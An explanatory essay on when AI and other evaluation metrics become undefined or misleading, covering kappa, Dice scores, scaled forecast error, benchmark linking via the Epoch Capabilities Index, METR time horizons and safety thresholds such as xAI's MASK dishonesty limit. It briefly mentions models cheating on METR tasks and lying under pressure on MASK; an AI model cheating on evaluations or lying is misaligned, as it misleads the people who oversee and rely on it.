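The analyst's own decisions need a separate check: repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as a different curve or a different definition of refusal. It is a warning sign if the conclusion changes or the estimates spread more widely than the published interval. Two reasonable changes reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12.0 hours to 5.3. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that rankings in medical imaging competitions are so sensitive to how organizers combine the scores that the winner may have won by chance.

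Each analysis takes little effort, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five decisions with three options each give 243 analyses. Agreement among all 243 can still be misleading if they share a mistaken assumption, such as wrong estimates of how long tasks take people.

### Change the input or the outcome

An evaluator can check a metric by changing the test in a way that shouldn't affect the score, such as using a new text encoding, rewording it with the same meaning, or reordering the answers, and then measuring again. If the score changes by more than it usually does between two runs of the unchanged test, that is a sign that the metric may have lost its meaning. For example, a note about the user's phone battery made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts much less coherent.

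This check at least doubles the number of model runs. It also can't show whether the model or the metric is at fault, because an irrelevant remark may make the model's answers worse. To test the metric alone, the evaluator can save the model's replies and change only the scoring, for instance by swapping the order in which an AI judge sees two answers. A stable score can still be meaningless. For example, a chat model's bits per byte hardly varies between runs but no longer indicates how capable the model is.

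Some changes to the results should move the score in a known direction. An evaluator can change one failure to a success in the saved results and recalculate the score. If the score falls, something is wrong. This happened with Opus 4.6, whose time horizon dropped when METR counted all its short tasks as passes.

The recalculation needs no new model runs, so a program can try it on each failure. But a metric can pass this check and still be undefined. For example, each extra correct answer raises a model's accuracy among attempted questions, even if the model has attempted almost none.

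### Known answers and unanswerable cases

A metric may have lost its meaning if a model does poorly on control cases, which are test items whose right answer nobody disputes. GPT-5.4 Mini refused few of the openly harmful controls in the protein-design test, so its refusals on the dual-use prompts were poor evidence that it recognized danger.

A dummy system can serve the same purpose. For example, a program that always declines to answer would be right on most questions in the 2025 *RefusalBench*, so the share of correct decisions is a bad score for that test. Dummy systems take little work to build, whereas experts have to write and check control cases. Controls also miss problems with disputed cases, because only clear cases can be controls.

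Raters can also report that an item has no right answer if the form includes a "cannot be judged" option. A high share of such replies, or a share that differs between systems, is a warning sign. But raters can underuse the option. AI agents that resolved forecasting questions, for example, voided only five when about 58 should have been void. Raters may also use the option to avoid hard items, which reduces coverage.

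Counting how many raters are unsure doesn't detect disagreement between confident raters. Few of the raters who judged a chatbot conversation about the lynching tree were unsure, yet they were far from agreeing. An evaluator can discover this kind of disagreement only by giving the same item to several raters.

### When Cohen's kappa is undefined

A check can fail in the same way as the metric it is supposed to test. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

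- κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before.

Suppose two raters each label all 100 chatbot replies as safe. They agree on every reply, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 1. Random labels in the same proportions would also agree every time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 1 and kappa is 0/0.

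Now suppose one rater flags three replies as unsafe and the other flags two different ones. They agree on 95%:

- p_e = 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.9512
- κ = (0.9500 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) = −0.02

If both raters had used each label half the time, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. The near-zero kappa is also sensitive to a single reply. If both raters had flagged one reply in common, agreement would have been 97% and kappa 0.39.

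Other measures set the chance level differently and stay defined:

| Measure | Raters agree on 95 safe replies and none of the flagged ones | Raters call all 100 replies safe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0/0 |
| G index (2 × p_o − 1) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both versions of the problem appear in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study in which people rated AI summaries of court decisions. On one question, kappa was −0.11 although the raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time. On another, both raters gave every item a 5, so the agreement statistics were undefined.

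*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. On the first, the raters agreed about 13 of 14 models, which gives a kappa of exactly 0 if one rater gave all 14 the same score and the other differed once. On the second, they agreed about all 14. With perfect agreement, kappa is either 1 or undefined (0/0), so the reported 0.00 must be a default value silently substituted for an undefined result.

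*Code as a Weapon* (2026), a collection of prompts for testing whether models will write malicious code, handles the problem better. Five judges sorted the prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In four of the source collections, nearly every prompt was a request for code. The paper therefore marks kappa as uninformative for those four and refers readers to raw agreement, which was 85% or higher.

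Some researchers would abandon kappa. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many measures of agreement on a million possible tables of results, called kappa a poor estimator, and preferred the G index. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa by pointing out that high reliability is hard to achieve, by any measure, when the items are nearly all alike.

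That defense seems right about the example. The two raters never flagged the same reply, so their labels give no evidence that they can recognize an unsafe one. An AC1 of 0.95 would therefore be falsely reassuring. When both raters call everything safe, no formula can show whether they would notice an unsafe reply. The remedy is to add some clearly unsafe replies to the set they rate.

*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends always reporting kappa with raw agreement and a measure such as AC1. Readers would need those figures to tell whether the kappa of 0.09 for prompts about pity in *DisaBench* came from real disagreement or from ratings that were nearly all the same.

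### Metrics Reloaded

Researchers in medical imaging have made one of the most systematic attempts to prevent such failures. They had good reason to, because the organizers of 24% of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022 had chosen metrics based on common practice, according to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. One well-known competition on finding cells called its score "mean average precision", although none of the three words had its usual meaning, and influential later papers copied the name.

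*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) sets out a procedure for choosing metrics. A group of 73 experts developed it, revising the proposals until more than 75% agreed on each part. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of facts about the task that in effect states a metric's domain. It includes whether some images contain nothing to find and whether the algorithm might mark nothing.

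Those entries matter for the Dice score, the standard measure of how well a model outlines a structure such as a tumor:

- Dice = 2 × pixels marked by both / (pixels the model marked + pixels the expert marked)

On a healthy scan, the expert marks nothing. If the model also marks nothing, the Dice score is 0/0, which is undefined, and if it marks even one pixel, the score is 0.

Suppose two models each score 0.80 on five scans with tumors. On five healthy scans, model A correctly marks nothing and model B marks one stray pixel each time:

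| Rule for a healthy scan with no marks | Average, model A | Average, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leave out | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Score 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend replacing undefined values in this kind of task with the worst possible value. This works when a model fails to produce an output, because otherwise it could raise its average by crashing on hard scans. But applied literally to a healthy scan, the rule gives model A a 0 for a correct answer. For detecting separate objects, they recommend an F1 score of 1 when there is nothing to find and the model finds nothing. F1 has the same formula as Dice but counts objects instead of pixels.

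Researchers still use different rules. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) leaves such cases out of its Dice average. For its other main metric, the distance between the two outlines, it scores the same cases as a perfect 0, and scores a case as 1,000 if only one outline is missing. The paper states these rules, so a reader can recalculate the results. *USE-Evaluator* (2022) suggests separately measuring how often the model correctly recognizes a scan as empty, which is more informative.

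No more than 7% of the experts disagreed with any part of the final *Metrics Reloaded* procedure. This shows consensus, but not that the procedure leads to better choices. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a list of correct metrics to test it against.

### Construct validity in language-model benchmarks

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 for full review.

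One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and a second converted the answers into standard categories. The results included:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores by exact match, at least partly | 81.3% |
| Compares results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
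| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Contested concepts such as harmlessness accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. Only about 41% of the benchmarks gave a widely accepted definition of what they measured. For the rest, a reader would struggle to say which models and inputs the metric applies to.

Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice to test their coding, and measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, so it can't become 0/0 as Cohen's kappa can. The average was 0.524, which corresponds to 76% raw agreement on a yes-or-no question or 64% on one with four options. Differences of a few points between the figures therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these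 conferences.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist, from defining the ability being measured to analyzing errors. They tried it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They were more cautious about claims that it measures logical reasoning, because the same score can't support that broader claim. No item on the checklist covers how a benchmark treats cases that have no score, so using it would not have revealed the problem with the healthy scans.

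A follow-up, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), checks validity using correlations between benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same ability should rank models similarly, and benchmarks for different abilities should rank them less similarly. This check can also become undefined. If every model gets 100% on one benchmark, its correlation with any other is 0/0.

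### Fixing the checks in advance

An analyst with eight checks to choose from could find a reason to dismiss many unwelcome results. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound metric, and the alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. A company that ran the checks only on tests where its model did worse than a competitor's could, on average, use real alarms to discredit more than half of those tests, even if all the metrics were sound.

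Evaluators should choose the checks before seeing the results and apply them to every model. Their plan should also state how large a change counts as an alarm and how they will respond to one. For a refusal test, it might say that if the ranking changes when the disputed prompts count as benign, the report will give both rankings and name no winner. An alarm then limits what the result can support without invalidating it entirely. For example, a metric that fails when the language changes may still be sound for comparing two models on the same English text.

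Some of this is already standard advice. *BIAS* (2019), a reporting guideline for medical imaging competitions, asks organizers to specify how they treat missing results when they rank entries. Bean and colleagues recommend using their checklist early in the design of a benchmark and explaining every skipped item. A review by Dhar and colleagues found that researchers have proposed preregistration, which means publicly filing a plan before a study, for tests that rely on human judges. But the conferences that publish most of this work require much less. The ACL's checklist for authors covers eight of the review's 22 concerns about evaluation, the NeurIPS checklist covers six, and neither covers construct validity.

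Evaluators will sometimes need a check that they thought of only after seeing the results. They can run it on every model and label it as a later addition. METR had a rule for cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also published the horizons it got by treating cheating in other ways. Readers could see which number followed from the usual rule, and METR could still say that the rule hadn't worked.

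## When and how to replace one measure with another

Once a check has shown that a metric has lost its meaning, an evaluator can respond in five ways:

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | The metric still works on the cases that matter for the decision | A stated limit of 16 hours on time horizons |
| Change the unit | The underlying quantity is sound, and only the divisor is at fault | Bits per byte in place of perplexity |
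| Report bounds | Every missing case has a true value that nobody has recorded yet | A pass rate of 60% to 80% when 20 of 100 answers are ungraded |
| Replace the metric | The question still matters, and another measure agrees with the old one where both work | Scores from samples for a model that gives no probabilities |
| Report no number | No true value exists, or the evidence fits almost any value | Precision for a classifier that raised no alarms |

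Narrowing the domain is the least disruptive change, because every score inside the new limits stays the same. But it doesn't help when the excluded cases are the ones people care about. For example, readers who know that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable still don't know how capable the strongest models are.

Old results remain usable after a change of unit if someone kept the figures needed to convert them. Bounds on a result are enough when every value between them leads to the same decision. For example, a model with a pass rate somewhere between 60% and 80% meets a requirement of 50% and misses one of 90%, but it could meet or miss one of 70%.

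Reporting no number is often the hardest response to accept, because readers who must make a decision may guess a number instead. An evaluator can still say what the other evidence supports, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Replacing a metric takes more evidence than the other responses because it requires showing that the new metric measures the same thing as the old one. METR's expenditure horizon, for example, is a sum of money rather than a length of task, so it can't simply continue the old series. Scientists faced the same problem long ago in measuring temperature.

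### Frozen thermometers

On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, the naturalist Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F. He trusted the thermometer because it was "not subject to the same deception as the senses", according to NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. But the reading was far too low. Mercury freezes at about −38°F and shrinks as it solidifies, so it fell far down the tube without the air getting any colder.

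The frozen thermometer still gave an upper bound, since the air must have been at −38°F or below. But nobody could state that bound without knowing mercury's freezing point. Joseph Adam Braun saw mercury freeze in St. Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60, in a mixture of snow and nitric acid. Two decades later, Thomas Hutchins placed a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled them together. The mercury in the cylinder froze first, while the thermometer was still liquid and working, so its reading of −40°F gave the lower limit of its own range.

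Measuring temperatures below −38°F, where mercury freezes, required another substance. Alcohol stays liquid far below that point, so a scientist can compare alcohol and mercury thermometers where both work, then rely on alcohol alone at lower temperatures. But Jean-André De Luc argued in 1772 that mercury contracts evenly as it cools and alcohol doesn't. His claim is difficult to check, because showing that a liquid contracts evenly requires another way to measure the temperature.

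In 1837, Claude Pouillet compared ways of measuring temperature that relied on different physical effects. An air thermometer, which uses the expansion of air, and a thermocouple, which uses the electric current from a junction of two metals, agreed down to the temperature of a paste made with dry ice. The thermocouple put mercury's freezing point at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. The modern value is −38.8°C, so all these readings were more than a degree too low despite their close agreement.

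Chang uses such cases to derive two criteria for extending a measure into a new range. The overlap criterion is that the old and new standards should give consistent results wherever both work. The conformity criterion is that the new standard should fit whatever people already know about the new range. For example, people knew that some furnaces were hotter than others before any thermometer could survive in one.

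The International Temperature Scale of 1990 builds overlap into the definition of temperature. It assigns a method to each range, in kelvins above absolute zero:

| Range | Method |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 5 K | Pressure of helium vapor |
| 3 to 24.6 K | Pressure of a fixed volume of helium gas |
| 13.8 to 1,235 K | Electrical resistance of platinum |
| Above 1,235 K | Radiation from the hot object |

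Where two ranges overlap, both methods have equal status, although very precise measurements can differ slightly. Two ranges meet without overlapping at 1,235 K, the freezing point of silver, which serves as their shared reference point. The temperature at which solid, liquid and vapor mercury coexist, −38.8°C, is now one of the fixed points for calibrating platinum thermometers.

### From percentage error to scaled error

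Forecasters of quantities such as sales often express an error as a percentage of the actual value, which is undefined when that value is zero. They use percentages so that they can average errors over series of very different sizes. Without some such adjustment, a few large series can decide the result. In one forecasting competition, five of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings by root mean squared error, according to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*.

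That paper also notes that percentage error suits only data with a meaningful zero. If the forecast is 2°C and the actual temperature is 1°C, the error is 100%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 35.6° and 33.8°, and the error is about 5%.

Even with a meaningful zero, percentage error is infinite when the actual value is zero and the forecast isn't. If both are zero, it is 0/0. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different divisor, the average error that a very simple forecast would have made on past data. The simple forecast is that each value will equal the one before it:

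- Percentage error = |actual − forecast| / |actual|
- Scaled error = |actual − forecast| / average size of the past changes

Suppose an online service had 2, 4, 3 and 6 outages in the past four months. The changes were 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. A forecaster then predicts the next three months:

| Month | Forecast | Actual | Error | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.5 |
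| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Infinite | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 1.33 | Infinite | 0.67 |

The average scaled error of 0.67 means the forecaster's errors were two-thirds as large as those of the simple forecast on the past data. Skipping month 6 would have given a percentage error of 22.5%, which looks respectable only because it leaves out the forecaster's worst month.

This is a clean replacement because both metrics are meant to put errors from large and small series on a common scale. The new divisor is also fixed before the forecasts begin and is the same for every forecaster, so dividing by it doesn't change how forecasters rank on a single series.

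Scaled error is itself undefined if all the past values are equal, because the average change is then zero. This could easily happen with rare events, such as serious accidents at a company that had none in the past four months. If the past values are nearly constant, scaled error is defined but can be very large. For example, if the number of outages changed only once in 21 months, and only by one, the average change is 1/20, or 0.05. A forecast that is off by one outage then has a scaled error of 20, and this one series could dominate an average over many series.

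### Linking two tests

Hyndman and Koehler's metric can be calculated for any past forecast still on file. Replacing a test with a harder one is more difficult, because most old models have never been run on the new test. Evaluators then use linking, which converts scores on one measure to scores on another using systems or cases measured on both.

Suppose two models score 40 and 60 on the old test, and 10 and 20 on the new one. A gain of 20 points on the old test corresponds to a gain of 10 on the new one, which gives this line:

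- New score = 0.5 × old score − 10

A later model scores 45 on the new test. Solving for the old score gives (45 + 10)/0.5, or 110, but the maximum score on the old test is 100, so 110 is only an extrapolation of the line. Any score above 40 on the new test has the same problem. An evaluator can say at most that the later model is probably beyond what the old test can measure.

The conversion is also fragile outside the range of the two shared models. Suppose the better model's score of 20 on the new test could easily have been 18 or 22:

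| Better model's new score | Old equivalent of a new score of 15 | Old equivalent of a new score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 52.5 | 127.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 110 |
| 22 | 48.3 | 98.3 |

A two-point uncertainty barely changes the result for a model between the two shared models, but it changes the later model's result by almost 30 points, enough to determine whether that result is a possible score.

With only one model scored on both tests, an evaluator can align the two scales at a single point but can't tell how many new points equal one old point. A second model gives that ratio if the relationship is a straight line, but checking whether it is straight takes at least a third, because a line can be drawn through any two points. If the line through the first two implies that a third model with 50 on the old test should score about 15 on the new one, a score of 11 would suggest a curve.

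The potter Josiah Wedgwood made a bad link of this kind in 1782. Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and connected this scale to Fahrenheit through the expansion of a piece of silver. The low end of the silver scale overlapped with mercury thermometers and the high end with the clay. The figures in the NYU notes imply this conversion:

- °F = 1,077 + 130 × clay degrees

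Gold melted at 32 degrees on the clay scale, which was first converted to 5,237°F. The modern figure is 1,948°F. A later conversion, which counted each clay degree as fewer Fahrenheit degrees, turned the same reading into 2,518°F, so most of the error came from the first conversion. The clay readings also placed copper's melting point well below gold's, although it is slightly higher, and no conversion that gives higher temperatures for higher readings can correct that order.

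### Joining many benchmarks

Wedgwood linked two scales through a third. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models. Epoch AI, the research organization where three of the five contributors work, now publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then predicts each score as follows:

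- Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty (D) equals its capability (C). A higher slope (a) means the score rises more quickly around that point. A program tries different values of C, D and a until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Many sets of values would fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%, so the test barely separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, their predicted scores would be 4% and 50%.

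Models don't all have to take every benchmark, and only about a fifth of the possible scores exist, but the benchmarks they take must overlap enough. If one group of models had taken only old tests and another only new ones, the whole second group could move up or down the scale without changing any prediction. The program would still print a comparison between the groups, but a small penalty that discourages large values would silently determine the result. Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out models with three or fewer scores.

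The index does fairly well on Chang's two criteria. For conformity, its ranking broadly matches users' experience of which models are better. For overlap, it closely follows the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on advanced AI, credits the technique with "great empirical success". But the current index is no longer an independent check on METR's results, because Epoch AI lists METR's time horizons among its benchmarks.

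Ho and colleagues are open about the assumptions:

- One number describes a model's capability. This is only roughly true, since Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.
- Scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Guessing can keep real scores above 0%, and faulty questions can keep them below 100%.
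- The selection of benchmarks is reasonable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same.

Difficulty estimates are also least certain for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and so most of the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

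### What one point means

Epoch AI set the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores are exact by definition, while those of other models have margins of error. Claude Opus 5, for example, scores 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7. Epoch AI's FAQ describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not be linear in these points.

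Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*. The scores determine how the models rank, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the curve that the method assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. This equivalence follows from the formula and is not an empirical finding about AI.

The sizes of the gaps between models would depend on convention even if the curve fitted perfectly. Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced. If we recorded e^C instead of each capability C, their values would be 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. We could adjust the formula to keep every predicted score the same, but the second gap would be nearly three times the first. The adjusted formula has the same form as METR's curve for time horizons, which is why steady progress on Epoch's index can appear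 as exponential growth on METR's chart.

Lewis uses two Claude models to show how much this matters. METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On Epoch's index, the same update is a gain of 5 points, compared with 24 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The result on Epoch's index seems more plausible, but that doesn't show that the index measures capability correctly.

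Temperature had the same difficulty at first. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) asks what had to be stabilized before "how hot" could be measured as a number. Part of the answer is fixed points such as the freezing of water, which happens the same way every winter. Lewis points out that AI has very few such fixed points, and that people design new benchmarks to separate current models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on LessWrong, also doubts that adding more benchmarks would make the distortions cancel out.

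The criticism matters little for rankings but is more serious for claims about the pace of progress. Anthropic uses its own version of the index and has judged new models by their distance from a trend of about 13.6 points a year, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though the cause was uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Changing the index's zero or unit would not change that ratio. But if a point near the top of the scale represents only about half as much improvement as a point lower down, the acceleration disappears.

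Random error can also look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a speed-up raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

### A broken series

Replacing a metric makes old and new results harder to compare. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper and scores 150 in the published index, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchor points. A change of unit is harmless if everyone knows about it, but new benchmarks can also change the gaps between models. For example, METR's estimate of the recent doubling time became shorter when it switched to its January 2026 task suite, even though the models had not changed.

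The best protection is to run both measures on the same models for a while and publish both sets of results. The old measure can stay in use within its domain, as mercury thermometers did in ordinary weather.

It may help to give the new measure a new name. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that each method of measurement defines its own concept, so a length measured with a ruler and one measured with light should strictly have different names. Chang thinks this goes too far, because people had a meaningful idea of a very hot furnace before they could measure its temperature. Bridgman's rule is still useful for keeping records, because different names show readers where a chart changes from one test to another.

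### Choosing a flattering successor

Several new measures may be defensible, and they can give opposite answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't measure. A company could cite the loss to look cautious or the index to attract customers.

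The same freedom exists for trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. Progress had stayed steady on the fourth, which came from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it might have missed a real acceleration there. Still, someone choosing only one of these four measures as a replacement could also choose whether to report an acceleration.

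An evaluator can limit this freedom by choosing the new measure for its agreement with the old one on older models, before seeing how the newest models score on it. Outsiders also need enough data to check the choice, which may be hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

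### Thresholds tied to the old measure

Safety policies sometimes name a particular metric, so replacing the metric can accidentally change the policy. For example, one condition for deployment in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether models lie under pressure (quoted in the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*).

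Suppose xAI had replaced MASK with a test on which models lie less often. Two models with dishonesty rates of 40% and 60% on MASK have rates of 25% and 45% on the new test. Both rates are 15 points lower, so the old limit of 50% corresponds to 35% on the new test. If xAI had switched tests but kept the limit of "less than 1 out of 2", the second model would have gone from failing to passing without becoming more honest.

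Narrowing a metric's domain can have the same effect. According to the LessWrong post, xAI argued that the MASK results for its model Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because it expected people to use the model for coding, not as a general assistant. The threshold had no exception for coding models. Such an exception may be justified, but a policy offers little protection if the developer can add exceptions after seeing the results.

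Limits on perplexity would need similar rules. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could start training models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in blanks. It might then be unclear whether the developer was evading the limit or had found a better method. Larsen and colleagues still favor such a limit, provided that a reasonable third party applies it and the standard can change.

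A policy can state in advance who may replace a metric and how to convert its threshold. It can also require new models to pass both tests until enough models have results on both to check the conversion. In the MASK example, a model would need a rate below 50% on the old test and below 35% on the new one. This would sometimes hold back an acceptable model, but the developer couldn't loosen the limit just by changing the test.
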